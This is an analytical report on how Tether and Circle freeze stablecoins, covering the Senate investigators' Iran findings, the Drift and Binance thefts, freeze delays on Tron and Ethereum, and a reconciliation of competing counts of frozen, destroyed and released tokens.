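Tether and Circle also both blacklisted a wallet of the Iranian exchange Wallex early in 2026, according to BeInCrypto's article on the April freeze. OFAC did not sanction Wallex until June, so something else must have prompted the two companies. If Circle followed its policy, it was complying with a legal order or another law. The wallet was a "hot wallet", which an exchange uses for everyday payments, so the frozen tokens may well have included money that Wallex owed to ordinary customers.

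### The Senate investigators' charge against Tether

On 28 September 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal published a report by the subcommittee's Democratic investigators. They examined 846 addresses that authorities had sanctioned or targeted for seizure over ties to Iran and its allies, and found that 84 percent had dealt exclusively or almost exclusively in USDT. His announcement, *Blumenthal Releases PSI Report Detailing how Lutnick-Linked Crypto Firm Tether Props Up* (2026), describes USDT as Iran's way around the sanctions on its banks. Of 757 addresses that the investigators connected with terrorism financing, 87 percent had mostly used USDT, according to The Block's *Tether’s USDT at center of Iran’s shadow banking network* (2026).

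These percentages are weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Crypto Valley Journal's *US senator seeks probes into Tether over Iran wallets* points out that they only measure how common USDT is among addresses that authorities had already sanctioned or blocked. Iranian exchanges trade heavily in USDT, which is also by far the larger of the two tokens, so it would probably dominate such a sample even if Tether handled freezes perfectly.

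The charge about Tether's conduct rests on two other findings. The investigators concluded that before 2024 Tether did not consistently freeze addresses that counter-terrorism agencies had designated, and that without a sanctions or seizure notice it still fails to act on addresses with strong signs of illicit finance, even when their ties to Iran or to terrorist organizations are public knowledge. They say this leniency led Hamas, which had raised money in bitcoin and a mix of other cryptocurrencies, to begin promoting USDT instead.

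Tether's record mostly supports the finding about the years before 2024. In 2022 it said it would not freeze an address because of a sanctions listing alone, and it changed that policy only in December 2023. It did freeze some addresses in that period, including 32 in October 2023 that it linked to illegal activity in Ukraine and Israel, as Shome reports. The story about Hamas is weaker evidence of what leniency does, because anyone raising money has another reason to prefer a token that stays at a dollar.

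The finding about the present is harder to judge. The investigators want Tether to freeze addresses based on public information, before any authority asks it to. Public attributions are sometimes wrong, and a company that acted on every plausible one would freeze innocent people's tokens. But Tether's terms expressly allow it to freeze addresses when it thinks that is prudent, and it advertises its monitoring, so it can hardly claim that it lacks the power or that nobody is watching.

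Tether replied the same day that it had supported freezing nearly $550 million in Iran-linked USDT in 2026, according to Reuters' *Tether USDT aids Iran funding, Senate report says*. The April and July freezes make up about $475 million of that. Ardoino added that authorities can see far more on public blockchains than they can with cash, and that Tether can act when law enforcement gives it credible information.

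Ardoino's reply to the Senate does not directly answer the charge that Tether failed to freeze, as Crypto Valley Journal observes. It also does not quite fit his statement in April, which credited real-time monitoring, because it describes Tether as acting when the police bring something to it. The reply does not mention monitoring, though he would have had good reason to mention it if it is the main source of Tether's freezes, as BlockSec infers.

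One party's staff wrote the report, and the full subcommittee has not adopted it. Blumenthal also used it to attack the Trump administration. He pointed out that Cantor Fitzgerald, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to run and his children now control, owns 5 percent of Tether, and asked whether Tether had received lenient treatment. The blockchain data cannot test that accusation, and the count of addresses does not depend on it.

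### The Drift theft

On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on Solana. Some of the proceeds were in USDC for hours afterwards, but Circle did not freeze them.

Circle technically could have frozen the stolen USDC. Its staff would have had to identify the thieves' addresses, which investigators were tracking publicly, and keep up as the money moved. A freeze would have held only the USDC still at those addresses, and it would not by itself have returned anything to Drift's customers.

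It is less clear whether Circle's policy allowed a freeze. No court was going to issue an order within hours, so Circle would have had to rely on the exception for threats to USDC's security or integrity. Circle has sole discretion over what counts as such a threat, so it could have stretched the exception to cover a theft of this size. But the policy's example concerns stolen Circle keys, and at Drift the token had worked as designed. The USDC terms would have given Circle a stronger basis for a freeze.

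Circle could also have asked law enforcement for a direction to freeze, since its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, accepts directions from law enforcement as well as from courts. After the Binance theft, for example, Circle said it had acted with law enforcement. It matters how formal such a direction must be, because prosecutors complain that their requests are refused.

ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, responded to Drift with a list of 15 cases in which he says Circle froze tokens too late or not at all. He estimates that about $420 million got away, a figure that depends on his judgment of when Circle knew enough to act in each case. Victims would not have recovered all of it even if Circle had acted promptly, because some thieves would have moved their tokens first. Still, 15 cases make it hard to treat Drift as an isolated failure.

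Tether used the contrast with Circle to promote itself. Three weeks after the theft, in his statement on the Iranian addresses, Ardoino said, without naming anyone, that "recent events have shown what happens when platforms fail to move quickly". Tether also extended $127.5 million in funding to Drift. It competes with Circle for users, so it has a commercial interest in being known as the issuer that helps.

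### Complaints from New York and Wisconsin

In January 2026, before Drift, prosecutors in New York State wrote to US senators that Circle had refused to freeze USDC for law enforcement without a court order, ICIJ reports. Scott Simons, a police detective in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, told the journalists that he had seen more than a dozen cases around the country in which Circle declined a request or the court order came too late.

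The New York prosecutors also accused Circle of ignoring court orders to return stolen money, and suggested it does so because it keeps collecting interest on the dollars behind frozen USDC for as long as the freeze lasts. That incentive is small. Circle's reserves earn roughly 3.6 percent a year, based on its income for the third quarter of 2026. The blockchain researcher Yury Serov counted at least 119 million frozen USDC, which would earn about $4 million a year at that rate, compared with more than $2.5 billion for the reserves as a whole. Tether has the same incentive but says it has reissued $1.1 billion of illicitly obtained USDT.

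The Wisconsin case concerns the return of frozen money. Around May 2025, a man in Walworth County received a text message from a stranger who called herself Lenora. She convinced him that they were in a relationship, then persuaded him to put savings into a fake investment platform. In August, a county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC that had gone from the platform to a private wallet, and Circle did so immediately.

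In December a judge signed a warrant ordering Circle to invalidate the frozen tokens and send the same number of new ones to the sheriff's office. Circle replied that it could not do this. State prosecutors then charged the company with a misdemeanor for disobeying the court. Karen Greenway, a former FBI agent, called such a charge against a major financial firm highly unusual. Circle considers the complaint meritless and disputes that the court has jurisdiction over the company.

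Both sides are partly right about the technology. Circle could not have carried out the warrant with its present code, but it can replace that code, as Joshua Cooper-Duckett, a tracing expert who works for theft victims, told ICIJ. Circle did not answer when the journalists asked whether it could make that change.

Circle disclosed an alternative in a footnote to its court filing. Under a general agreement with federal prosecutors on compensating victims, it could permanently freeze certain USDC and, it appears, issue new tokens of equal value. The result for the victim is much the same as if Circle had destroyed the tokens and reissued them. Circle avoids paying twice, however, only if the permanently frozen tokens no longer need dollars behind them. It did not say whether it would offer the same arrangement in Wisconsin.

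### Whether an issuer should wait for an order

Allaire defended the policy in Seoul in April 2026, two weeks after Drift. He argued that Circle treats USDC as a regulated financial product and freezes it only when the law requires it to (Miller, 2026, *Circle's CEO Justifies USDC Freeze Policy Amid Rising Criticism*). In a blog post earlier that year, Circle said it limits freezes to protect users from "arbitrary or politically motivated interference".

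There are reasons to wait for a legal order besides avoiding lawsuits. A valid signature does not show whether the owner or a thief made it, and a reported theft may be a dispute between business partners. Courts can hear both sides and settle such claims, which a compliance department working overnight cannot do. A company that freezes at its own discretion will also attract requests from people with a grievance and some influence, and from governments. If an official wants a dissident's savings frozen, Circle can reply that it acts only on legal orders, which would be harder for an issuer known for doing the police informal favours. The rule protects holders least where courts do what the government wants, but even there it leaves a document that somebody can challenge.

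The critics reply that a USDC transfer takes seconds and a court order takes days, so requiring the order first will prevent a freeze in most fast thefts. They can also point out that wrongly freezing an innocent person's tokens does less harm than letting a thief go, because Circle can release a frozen balance intact, while stolen money is usually gone for good. Not acting is also a decision, and it favours whoever moves fastest. Circle's terms already give it the discretion to freeze without an order, and Tether has been freezing on request for years without holders abandoning USDT.

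That last comparison can be read either way, since Tether's holders may not know how it uses its discretion. Even a reversible freeze can do lasting harm, because a business that cannot pay its staff for a month may not survive until its tokens are released.

The critics' case is strongest for a theft like Drift's, where the victim is a known company that reports the loss itself and can point to the transactions. Circle would then run little risk of freezing the wrong party's tokens. Allaire's argument is strongest for private disputes and political cases. An issuer could treat the two differently by freezing tokens from publicly reported thefts for a few days, then releasing them unless a court had confirmed the freeze. The contract would not enforce the deadline, so holders would have to trust the issuer to keep it. Circle would also take on a legal risk that it now avoids, and the industry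 is still debating whether a law should protect issuers that freeze in good faith. Waiting carries a legal risk too, as the lawsuit over Drift has shown.

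## How quickly a freeze takes effect and how much leaves first

Waiting for a court order is only one of the things that can hold up a freeze. Suppose a thief takes Carla's million USDT on a Monday morning and moves it to a newly created address on Tron. Several people have to act before the token contract blocks the thief:

| Stage | Carla's case | Does the blockchain record the time? |
|---|---|---|
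| Detection | Carla notices on Monday evening that her tokens are gone | No |
| Attribution | A detective traces them to the thief's address on Wednesday | No |
| Request | The detective asks Tether on Thursday to freeze the address | No |
| Decision | Tether's staff agree on Friday morning | No |
| Proposal | One of Tether's key holders submits the freeze at 2:00 p.m. on Friday | Yes |
| Final approval | A second key holder approves it at 2:10 p.m., and the freeze takes effect | Yes |

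The blockchain also records when the thief's address first received USDT, so outsiders can measure two intervals. The freeze delay, from the proposal to the freeze taking effect, is ten minutes here. The response time, from the address's first funds to the freeze, is a little over four days. Tether took about one of those days, and Carla and the detective took the rest, but outsiders can't tell that from the blockchain.

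If the thief had taken USDC, the decision to freeze might have been the longest stage, because Circle usually waits for legal process, as it did in the Drift case. The timing studies by BlockSec and Bitquery are both about USDT.

### Attempts to time the earlier stages

Bitquery tried to measure how long two of the earlier stages took and gave up on both. The first ran from when an address's criminal connections became public to when Tether froze it. Bitquery couldn't measure this because its database records only when it labeled an address, which may be long after the connections became public.

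It then tried to measure how long Tether took to freeze addresses after OFAC sanctioned their owners. OFAC publishes the date it listed a person or organization, but not the date it added each address to the entry. Subtracting the listing date from the freeze date gave a median of 2,773 days, more than seven and a half years. For some addresses the result was sixteen years, longer than Ethereum or Tron has existed.

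Tether's claim about its own speed has a similar weakness. In response to the Senate investigators' report, Tether said it had frozen 99 percent of the addresses in question before Chainalysis tagged them as Iranian, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). A tag's date shows when Chainalysis updated its labels. Tether may have had good evidence about an address months earlier, and in some cases the freeze may have drawn Chainalysis's attention. The claim also doesn't show how much money left before the freezes.

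### From proposal to freeze

On Tron, two of Tether's key holders must approve a freeze. According to BlockSec, the first submits a publicly visible proposal and the second confirms it. The address works normally until that confirmation.

The delay sometimes lasts up to 44 minutes, according to BlockSec, though a later study by the same company points to longer waits.

A publicly visible proposal to freeze tokens gives some holders time to move them before the freeze takes effect. *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, an analysis by the compliance company AMLBot, calls this delay a "window of opportunity".

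BlockSec examined all 8,310 freeze proposals that Tether carried out on Ethereum and Tron between November 2017 and February 2026. In 449 of those cases (5.4%), money left between the proposal and the freeze, totaling $132.4 million on Tron and $83.1 million on Ethereum. One Tron address sent out $37.3 million of this in under four minutes on 5 June 2025.

You can't tell from the total how many holders reacted to a proposal, because addresses in regular use send payments all the time. In the fastest case, the money moved three seconds after the proposal, which may have been software reacting to it or a payment already in progress. Other holders may have been alarmed by something else, such as an exchange locking one of their accounts.

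Comparing the total with what left the same addresses in an equally long period before the proposals would help show whether the proposals prompted the transfers, but it wouldn't be conclusive. Suppose stolen tokens reach an empty address at noon, a key holder proposes a freeze at 12:05, and the thief sends the tokens on at 12:08. The address had nothing to send before noon, so the comparison would make it seem that the proposal prompted the transfer, even if the thief had never heard of freeze proposals.

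An immediate second approval would have frozen the whole $215.5 million, whatever the holders' reasons for sending it. Hiding the proposals but keeping the delay would have prevented only the transfers that holders made because they saw the proposals.

Slow approvals seem to be a major reason that funds leave before a freeze. In the cases that BlockSec counted as escapes, the median time between a freeze proposal and the first outgoing transfer was 77 minutes. Tether could therefore have prevented at least half of those escapes by approving every proposal within an hour.

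Some freezes take effect only after all the tokens have left. On 25 July 2026, Tether completed eleven freezes, three of them on addresses that were already empty. BlockSec reports that Tether had flagged those three for six-figure balances.

### Why Tether needs more than one approval

Tether could remove the delay by letting one key holder freeze addresses alone. But under USDT's current contract, the same key could then also create unlimited USDT, so the change would not be worth the risk. A second key holder can also catch a mistyped address or a weak case for freezing before someone loses access to their savings.

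Circle assigns the powers to freeze tokens and to issue new ones to separate addresses, so it could let one person freeze tokens quickly while requiring several people to approve new ones. Tether would have to change its contract, or put another program between its staff and the contract, to do the same.

But the second approval can follow the first within seconds if both key holders review the case before either submits anything. The need for a second signature therefore justifies some delay but hardly explains waits of more than an hour. Tether may have had other reasons for the longer waits, such as new doubts about a case, but the blockchain doesn't record them.

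### How much leaves over days and months

For most frozen addresses, the freeze delay is probably a tiny part of the response time. Bitquery found that in 2026 only 20.7 percent of freezes on Ethereum and 18.1 percent on Tron came within seven days of the address first receiving funds. Ethereum's share was 27.7 percent in 2023, so by this measure Tether has not become faster there.

Bitquery then grouped the frozen addresses by response time and calculated what share of the dollars each group had received was gone when the freeze took effect:

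| Response time | Gone on Ethereum | Gone on Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

When tokens were frozen within a week, 59 percent of the money was still there on Ethereum but only 28 percent on Tron, where most freezes now take place. Bitquery's summary that most of the money remains at that point is therefore wrong for Tron. Bitquery also claims that the share of money gone rises with each longer wait, but on Ethereum, waiting up to six months instead of up to one made no visible difference.

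The table's figures include ordinary spending, as Bitquery acknowledges, so they don't measure how much money left because Tether was slow. Suppose Ben runs a shop that takes in 10,000 USDT a month and pays all but 500 of it to suppliers. If Tether freezes his address in the first week, before he has paid any bills, nothing has left. If Tether freezes it after a year, he has received 120,000 USDT and spent 114,000, so 95 percent is gone. His address would contribute to the pattern in the table even though he wasn't trying to escape a freeze.

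The measured response time can also start long before there is anything to respond to. If Ben opened his address in 2021 and first received stolen tokens on a Monday in 2026, a freeze that afternoon would count as a five-year response time.

An address can still hold most of its money after a long response time. The two Iranian addresses that Tether froze in April 2026 belong in the slowest group on Tron, yet they still held at least 93 percent of what they had received.

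A few very large addresses can also distort the shares. Across all response times, 81.1 percent of the dollars on Ethereum and 98.5 percent on Tron had left before the freeze, but Bitquery warns against quoting those totals. Ten addresses received 29.4 percent of all the money, and more than 97 percent of what each one received passed straight through. No money had left the median frozen address on Ethereum before the freeze.

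Bitquery is too confident that its breakdown by response time avoids this problem. The breakdown also counts dollars rather than addresses, so one address with a very large sum can dominate its group. Medians for each group would show more clearly what happens at a typical address.

The fastest group may also be missing some escapes. Tether has little reason to freeze an address that a thief empties within an hour, and the table leaves out addresses that Tether never froze. Still, by Bitquery's count, 2,170 of 11,045 frozen addresses held no USDT when the freeze took effect, though some may never have received any.

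Tokens that leave an address before it is frozen can still be frozen later at another address. From the addresses that Tether froze within a week, $628.6 million had gone to other addresses that it also eventually froze. That was 2.4 times the total that had reached exchanges Bitquery could identify. Tether may have frozen less than $628.6 million at the receiving addresses, since some of the tokens may have already moved on.

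The exchanges may have stopped some of the rest by locking customers' accounts. At least $101.7 million on Ethereum, for example, reached deposit addresses at the exchange OKX. But Bitquery could identify the destination of only about two-fifths of the money that left before the freezes on Ethereum, and less than a quarter on Tron.

A thief who has another week before a freeze can surely move more money. To measure how much more, researchers would need to know when each theft took place and how much of the money at an address was stolen. The theft from Binance is a rare case in which both are fairly well known.

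### The Binance theft of 29 October 2026

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by daily trading volume. Thieves moved about $6.3 billion out of its wallets on a Thursday, and the freezes began almost at once:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October, over some 20 minutes | Thieves move most of the $6.3 billion |
| Within 30 minutes, by Tether's account | Tether freezes the stolen USDT |
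| Later on 29 October | The heads of Tether and Circle have announced freezes of $1.567 billion in USDT and more than $800 million in USDC |
| 31 October | The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean hacking group |
| 12 November | A US court issues a temporary restraining order covering the frozen USDC |
| 23 November | US prosecutors ask for the forfeiture of about $1.17 billion in USDC |

TRM Labs tracked the transfers across ten blockchains and put the loss at $6.36 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. The claim that Tether needed no more than 30 minutes comes from Tether itself. The US Secret Service said its investigators identified and froze stolen funds "within minutes of the hack", in a Justice Department announcement reprinted in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. Both had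 good reason to stress their speed, and neither statement includes the amount frozen by a given time.

The USDT freeze probably came in steps. CoinGape's *Binance Suspected of Suffering Over $5B Hack as Tether, Circle Freeze Assets* (2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, thanked Tether that day for freezing about $971 million and Circle for about $823 million. Tether's own figure was almost $600 million higher than Zhao's. Zhao may have had incomplete numbers, but Tether has to freeze addresses one by one, on each blockchain separately, so a freeze of this size would normally take several instructions. If so, the 30 minutes may apply only to the first.

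Even so, this was extremely fast, partly because the early stages took almost no time. The thieves emptied well-known wallets in public view. Semana's *Posible hackeo a Binance sacude al mundo de las criptomonedas* (2026) reports that a pseudonymous blockchain investigator called Spreek raised one of the first alarms and said the money had gone to a newly created address. The FBI attributed the theft two days later, but the freeze only required knowing which addresses held Binance's money, not who had stolen it.

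Tether and Circle also decided quickly and without full certainty. Both companies' chief executives still called it a "potential" hack or exploit when they announced the freezes. Outside observers had been reporting the break-in for several hours before Binance confirmed it, according to Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026). If Tether's 30-minute figure is right, it froze the tokens well before Binance publicly acknowledged the theft.

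Tether's key holders must also have approved the freeze within that half hour. An outsider can't tell whether they were on call or happened to be available, but requiring several approvals evidently did not prevent a fast freeze.

Circle's part is more surprising, given its reluctance in other cases. The prosecutors' complaint says that Circle restricted the addresses voluntarily, according to Coin Insider's *DOJ Seeks $1.1B USDC Forfeiture Linked to Binance Hack*. The court's restraining order came two weeks later, so waiting for it would have given the thieves that long to move the USDC. Allaire said the company acted in coordination with law enforcement. Circle can therefore freeze tokens on the day of a theft without a court order, at least when federal investigators are involved and the sum is very large.

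### What the thieves still moved

The Paypers reports that Tether said its early freeze stopped the attackers from transferring, swapping or laundering the funds. This is true of the frozen tokens but probably not of all the stolen USDT, because Spreek saw some of the connected wallets selling USDT on decentralized exchanges. They probably sold little, because Arkham counted nearly $1.6 billion in stolen USDT, very close to what Tether froze, although that count may leave out tokens already sold.

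The size of the theft probably worked against the thieves, because anyone selling a billion dollars' worth of tokens has to find buyers, and a trading pool gives worse prices the more they sell. On Tron, the thieves took about $628 million, of which Tether froze 378.7 million USDT. They needed two days to launder $242 million of the rest, and lost about $22 million of that to fees, poor prices and market movements. These figures come from the blockchain analyst SomaXBT, as reported in The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026). A thief with Carla's one million could sell it much faster and at better prices, so the Binance freeze is weak evidence that Tether could stop small thefts this way.

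The case also shows that even a very fast issuer cannot freeze ether or bitcoin. TRM Labs estimated that Tether, Circle and two smaller issuers, Ripple and World Liberty Financial, froze about $2.67 billion in stablecoins, or 42 percent of its estimate of the loss. The thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion. The FBI said they were converting other stolen assets mainly into ether.

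The one exception was on Arbitrum, a separate network that uses ether. Its Security Council, which has emergency powers, froze 8,426 ether and some of the network's own tokens, so whether ether can be frozen depends partly on which network it is on. The council's freezes added only about $30 million to the total.

Issuers froze a smaller share of the money stolen from Mercado Bitcoin, Brazil's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The attacker emptied wallets on at least ten blockchains in roughly 25 minutes and took about $49 million, of which issuers froze around $10 million, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. The issuers may have been slower than at Binance, or the exchange may have held a smaller share of its money in stablecoins.

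The amount frozen in the Binance case kept growing after the first day. Circle had frozen about $1.17 billion in USDC by the time prosecutors filed their complaint, according to The Block's *DOJ seeks $1.17 billion in USDC tied to Binance hack* (2026). The complaint covers 36 addresses on 18 blockchains, while TRM Labs had traced the theft on only ten. The Justice Department says the USDC includes laundered funds as well as direct proceeds. So Circle probably froze some of it later, after the thieves had moved it to other blockchains or exchanged other stolen assets for it.

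US authorities say they have helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion since the theft. Coin Insider points out that this figure combines very different outcomes, since frozen tokens may still be at the thieves' addresses. The $1.17 billion in frozen USDC was still there 25 days after the theft. Circle told prosecutors it could not transfer the tokens, but agreed to issue the same amount of new USDC to the United States once a court orders forfeiture.

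## How much has been frozen, destroyed and released

The Paypers reports that after the Binance theft, Tether put the total it had ever frozen at more than 7 billion USDT. Independent counts from before the theft range from $3.29 billion to $5.85 billion. They differ mostly because they stop at different dates and treat released addresses differently.

Fewer people have counted Circle's freezes. Monteoliva (2025), in *Onchain enforcement*, counted both companies' blacklists for Range, the compliance software company he runs.

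| Token and source | Counted up to | Chains | Addresses | Amount | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDT: Tether, in The Paypers | Early November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Over $7 billion | Everything Tether says it has frozen |
| USDT: BlockSec | 26 July 2026 | Ethereum, Tron | 9,597 | $5.69 billion | Addresses on the blacklist that day, but apparently the dollars of released addresses too |
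| USDT: Bitquery | 12 August 2026 | Ethereum, Tron | 11,045 | $5.85 billion | Every address ever frozen, with its balance at that moment |
| USDT: AMLBot | 7 October 2025 | Ethereum, Tron | 7,268 | $3.29 billion | Labeled 2023–2025, but apparently all freezes since 2017 |
| USDC: AMLBot | 7 October 2025 | Ethereum | 372 | $109 million | Blacklisted addresses and the USDC in them |
| USDC: Monteoliva | December 2025 | Ethereum, Tron | 564 | Not stated | Blacklisted addresses |
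| USDC: Bitquery | 12 August 2026 | Ethereum | 808 | Not stated | Every freeze, including those Circle later reversed |

### Reconciling the USDT counts

By 12 August, Tether had released 1,303 of the 11,045 addresses in Bitquery's count, which left 9,742 on the blacklist. BlockSec's count from seventeen days earlier was 145 lower, roughly the gap to expect given that Tether was adding about ten addresses a day. The counts are also close on each chain, differing by 17 addresses on Ethereum and 128 on Tron. Both companies read the same public events, so their agreement shows that they counted carefully, but not whether the freezes were right.

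BlockSec seems to leave released addresses out of its address count but keep their money in its dollar total. Those addresses held $751 million when Tether froze them. If that money is included, Bitquery's total is only $162 million higher than BlockSec's $5.69 billion, a gap that seventeen days of new freezes could explain. Without it, Bitquery's total falls to $5.10 billion, well below BlockSec's.

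Neither total is the amount frozen today. Bitquery added up what each address held when Tether froze it, calculating each balance from every payment into and out of the address up to that point. Bitquery tested this method on destroyed balances, because the contract records the exact amount destroyed, and its result matched to the cent in 2,270 of 2,288 cases.

To get from the balance at freezing to the balance now, you have to take out what Tether released or destroyed and add what people paid in later:

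| Bitquery's figures to 12 August 2026 | Billion USDT |
|---|---|
| Held at the moment of freezing | 5.85 |
| Held by addresses that Tether later released | −0.75 |
| Destroyed | −1.43 |
| Left, ignoring later payments | 3.66 |
| Paid in after the freeze | +0.92 |
| Left, counting all later payments | 4.58 |

The amount still frozen that day was probably between $3.66 billion and $4.58 billion, because some of the later payments went to addresses that Tether has since released. DailyCoin's *Inside Tether’s Freeze Machine*, which used BlockSec's data from some months earlier, gave a figure of $3.25 billion, not counting later payments.

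AMLBot's count of 7,268 addresses, which it presents as a total for 2023 to 2025, fits all of Tether's freezes since 2017. Bitquery counted 8,024 freezes by the end of 2025, and BlockSec counted 755 newly frozen addresses in the last three months of that year. Subtracting BlockSec's count from Bitquery's leaves 7,269 freezes through September 2025. Only about 6,100 freezes took place between the start of 2023 and September 2025.

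AMLBot also describes the $3.29 billion as money the wallets still held, which seems unlikely. Adding the $1.93 billion that BlockSec counted in freezes from October 2025 to June 2026 gives $5.2 billion, close to the other running totals. If AMLBot had excluded the tokens that Tether had already destroyed or released, the sum should have been well below those totals.

Tether's $7 billion is plausible too. Bitquery's $5.85 billion plus the $1.57 billion from the Binance theft makes $7.4 billion, before counting any other freezes between mid-August and November. Tether may be leaving out funds it has released. In April 2026 it claimed to have frozen more than $4.4 billion, up from the $2.9 billion it reported in 2025. Some time after that announcement, DailyCoin counted $5.17 billion ever frozen, or $4.57 billion excluding released balances.

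Roughly 3 percent of all USDT is now frozen. This estimate adds the Binance freezes to the $3.66 billion to $4.58 billion still frozen in August, then divides by Tether's supply of $183.5 billion at the end of September. It leaves out other freezes, releases and destructions since August. Before the theft, the share was between 2 and 2.5 percent. Dividing the full $7 billion by the supply would overstate the current share, because destroyed tokens no longer count toward the supply.

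### Growth and the shift to Tron

Tether made more than half of its freezes after the start of 2025:

| Year | Freezes counted by Bitquery |
|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 16 |
| 2020 | 246 |
| 2021 | 336 |
| 2022 | 565 |
| 2023 | 715 |
| 2024 | 1,980 |
| 2025 | 4,166 |
| 2026, to 12 August | 3,061 |

The number of addresses frozen can be a poor guide to the amount of money frozen. In 2025, Tether froze $1.26 billion at 4,163 addresses. On 12 July of that year, it froze 796 addresses that together held just $1.99 million, according to DailyCoin. That day accounted for almost a fifth of the year's freezes but less than 0.2 percent of the money frozen. In the first half of 2026, Tether froze more money at fewer addresses, about $1.66 billion at 2,463, by BlockSec's monthly counts. The two Iranian addresses from April 2026 account for a fifth of that amount.

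Tron overtook Ethereum in yearly freezes in 2022 and accounted for 87 percent of all freezes in 2026, according to Bitquery. Its share of the dollar value frozen rose from 68 percent in 2025 to 95 percent in the first half of 2026, by BlockSec's counts, though only about half of all USDT is on Tron. Bitquery's explanation is that more USDT changes hands on Tron because transfers there cost cents. Monteoliva adds, citing the tracing company zeroShadow, that North Korean hackers use Tron as a key route for cashing out.

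Most of the money was at a small number of addresses. Bitquery found these balances at the moment of freezing, leaving out addresses that held nothing:

| | Ethereum | Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Median balance | $53,300 | $64,744 |
| Mean balance | $752,109 | $618,606 |
| Largest balance | $100.0 million | $212.9 million |
| Share held by the top 1% of addresses | 41.4% | 43.8% |
| Share held by the top 10% of addresses | 82.9% | 80.2% |
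| Addresses with less than $1,000 | 353 | 1,124 |

The top 1 percent of frozen addresses, about 90 across the two chains, hold roughly $2.5 billion in total. Whether a year's dollar total is high or low therefore depends on a few large cases. These are unlike the typical frozen address, which holds about as much as a person's savings or a small firm's cash.

### What Tether has destroyed

By 12 August 2026, Tether had destroyed $1.43 billion at 2,434 addresses, or 22 percent of the addresses it had ever frozen. According to Bitquery, $854 million of this was on Ethereum and $581 million on Tron. Tether had frozen almost twice as much on Tron as on Ethereum, but many of the Tron freezes are recent, and it usually waits months before it destroys a balance. Tron's share of the destroyed total will therefore probably grow.

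BlockSec found that Tether destroyed $698 million in 2025, equal to 55.6 percent of what it froze that year. But much of what it destroyed had been frozen earlier. For example, the largest balance it destroyed on 18 June 2025 was $87.5 million at an address it had frozen in November 2023. Since 2017, Tether has destroyed about a quarter of what it has frozen. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide from the law firm EMM Legal, misstates BlockSec's finding when it says that Tether destroyed more than half of all frozen USDT in 2025.

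Tether says it has reissued about 1.2 billion USDT to rightful owners and law enforcement in fraud and theft cases, according to The Paypers. If that figure and Bitquery's are both right, Tether has destroyed at least $230 million more than that. It may have reissued some of the difference in other cases, such as terrorist financing.

### How many addresses Tether releases

Bitquery's 1,303 releases are 11.8 percent of all the addresses Tether has frozen. BlockSec's report on 2025 gives a rate of 3.6 percent because it counts only addresses that Tether both froze and released that year, 150 out of 4,163. This excludes another 231 addresses that Tether released in 2025 but had frozen earlier. EMM Legal misreads the 3.6 percent as the share of blacklisted addresses that Tether has "ever" removed.

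Suppose Tether freezes 100 addresses on 1 December and releases ten of them in March. BlockSec's method gives a release rate of zero for the year of the freeze, while Bitquery's gives 10 percent by the end of March. Even Bitquery's rate may be too low for recent freezes, because more than a quarter of the freezes in its data were less than eight months old and Tether could still reverse some of them.

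The median time to release differs for the same reason. BlockSec found a median of 18.2 days, but its sample could not include addresses that were frozen for more than a year before release. Bitquery covered all releases since 2017 and found a median of 49 days on Tron and 386 days on Ethereum. Tether made 23.1 percent of the Tron releases and 18.8 percent of the Ethereum releases within 30 days.

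The 386-day median on Ethereum leaves out everyone still waiting, so it isn't a reliable forecast for a newly frozen holder. A single batch of releases can also shift it. On 24 March 2025, Tether released 95 Ethereum addresses and one on Tron, according to DailyCoin. Those 95 are more than a quarter of all the Ethereum releases in Bitquery's count. If Tether froze them at about the same time, that batch would have had a large effect on the median.

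Tron may have had a similar surge in releases in 2026. DailyCoin counted 456 there in BlockSec's data some time after the April freezes, and Bitquery counted 958 by mid-August. If both counts are right, Tether released about 500 Tron addresses within a few months. Few of those releases could have happened in June, when BlockSec recorded 14 across both chains.

The money released is less evenly spread than the addresses:

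| | Addresses released | Share of addresses ever frozen | Balance when frozen | Share of dollars ever frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 345 | 11.3% | $451 million | 22.4% |
| Tron | 958 | 12.0% | $300 million | 7.8% |

DailyCoin suggests that more of the Ethereum holders are institutions that can afford to contest a freeze. That may be true, but AMLBot links the unusually high amounts released in November and December 2024 to cases in which victims got their money back.

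### Circle's smaller blacklist

According to Bitquery, Tether had made 3,068 freezes on Ethereum by August 2026 and Circle had made 808. Circle had reversed 27.6 percent of those 808 freezes, which leaves about 585 addresses blocked, close to the 564 that Monteoliva found eight months earlier. He also writes that Circle had blacklisted more than 2,700 addresses on Ethereum, but this must be a mistake, since he puts Circle's share of all Ethereum blacklisting at about 16 percent.

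AMLBot's count of 372 frozen addresses is much lower than Monteoliva's 564, and the difference in dates can't explain the gap. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* describes the 372 as the total since USDC's launch and still gave that figure in early 2026, after Monteoliva's count.

Circle's policy of waiting for legal orders explains part of the gap between the two issuers. zeroShadow told Monteoliva that the gap also exists because police often don't bother to ask Circle for a temporary freeze, since Circle resists replacing frozen tokens and the victim would gain nothing.

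The dollar amount was also small until the Binance theft. AMLBot's $109 million is about 0.14 percent of the $78 billion of USDC that Fortune (2026) reported in April. *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026) puts frozen USDC at more than $1 billion, citing earlier work by Griffin and colleagues, but no count of the blacklist from that period is close to that figure. Frozen USDC passed $1 billion only after the theft, when Circle froze about $1.17 billion.

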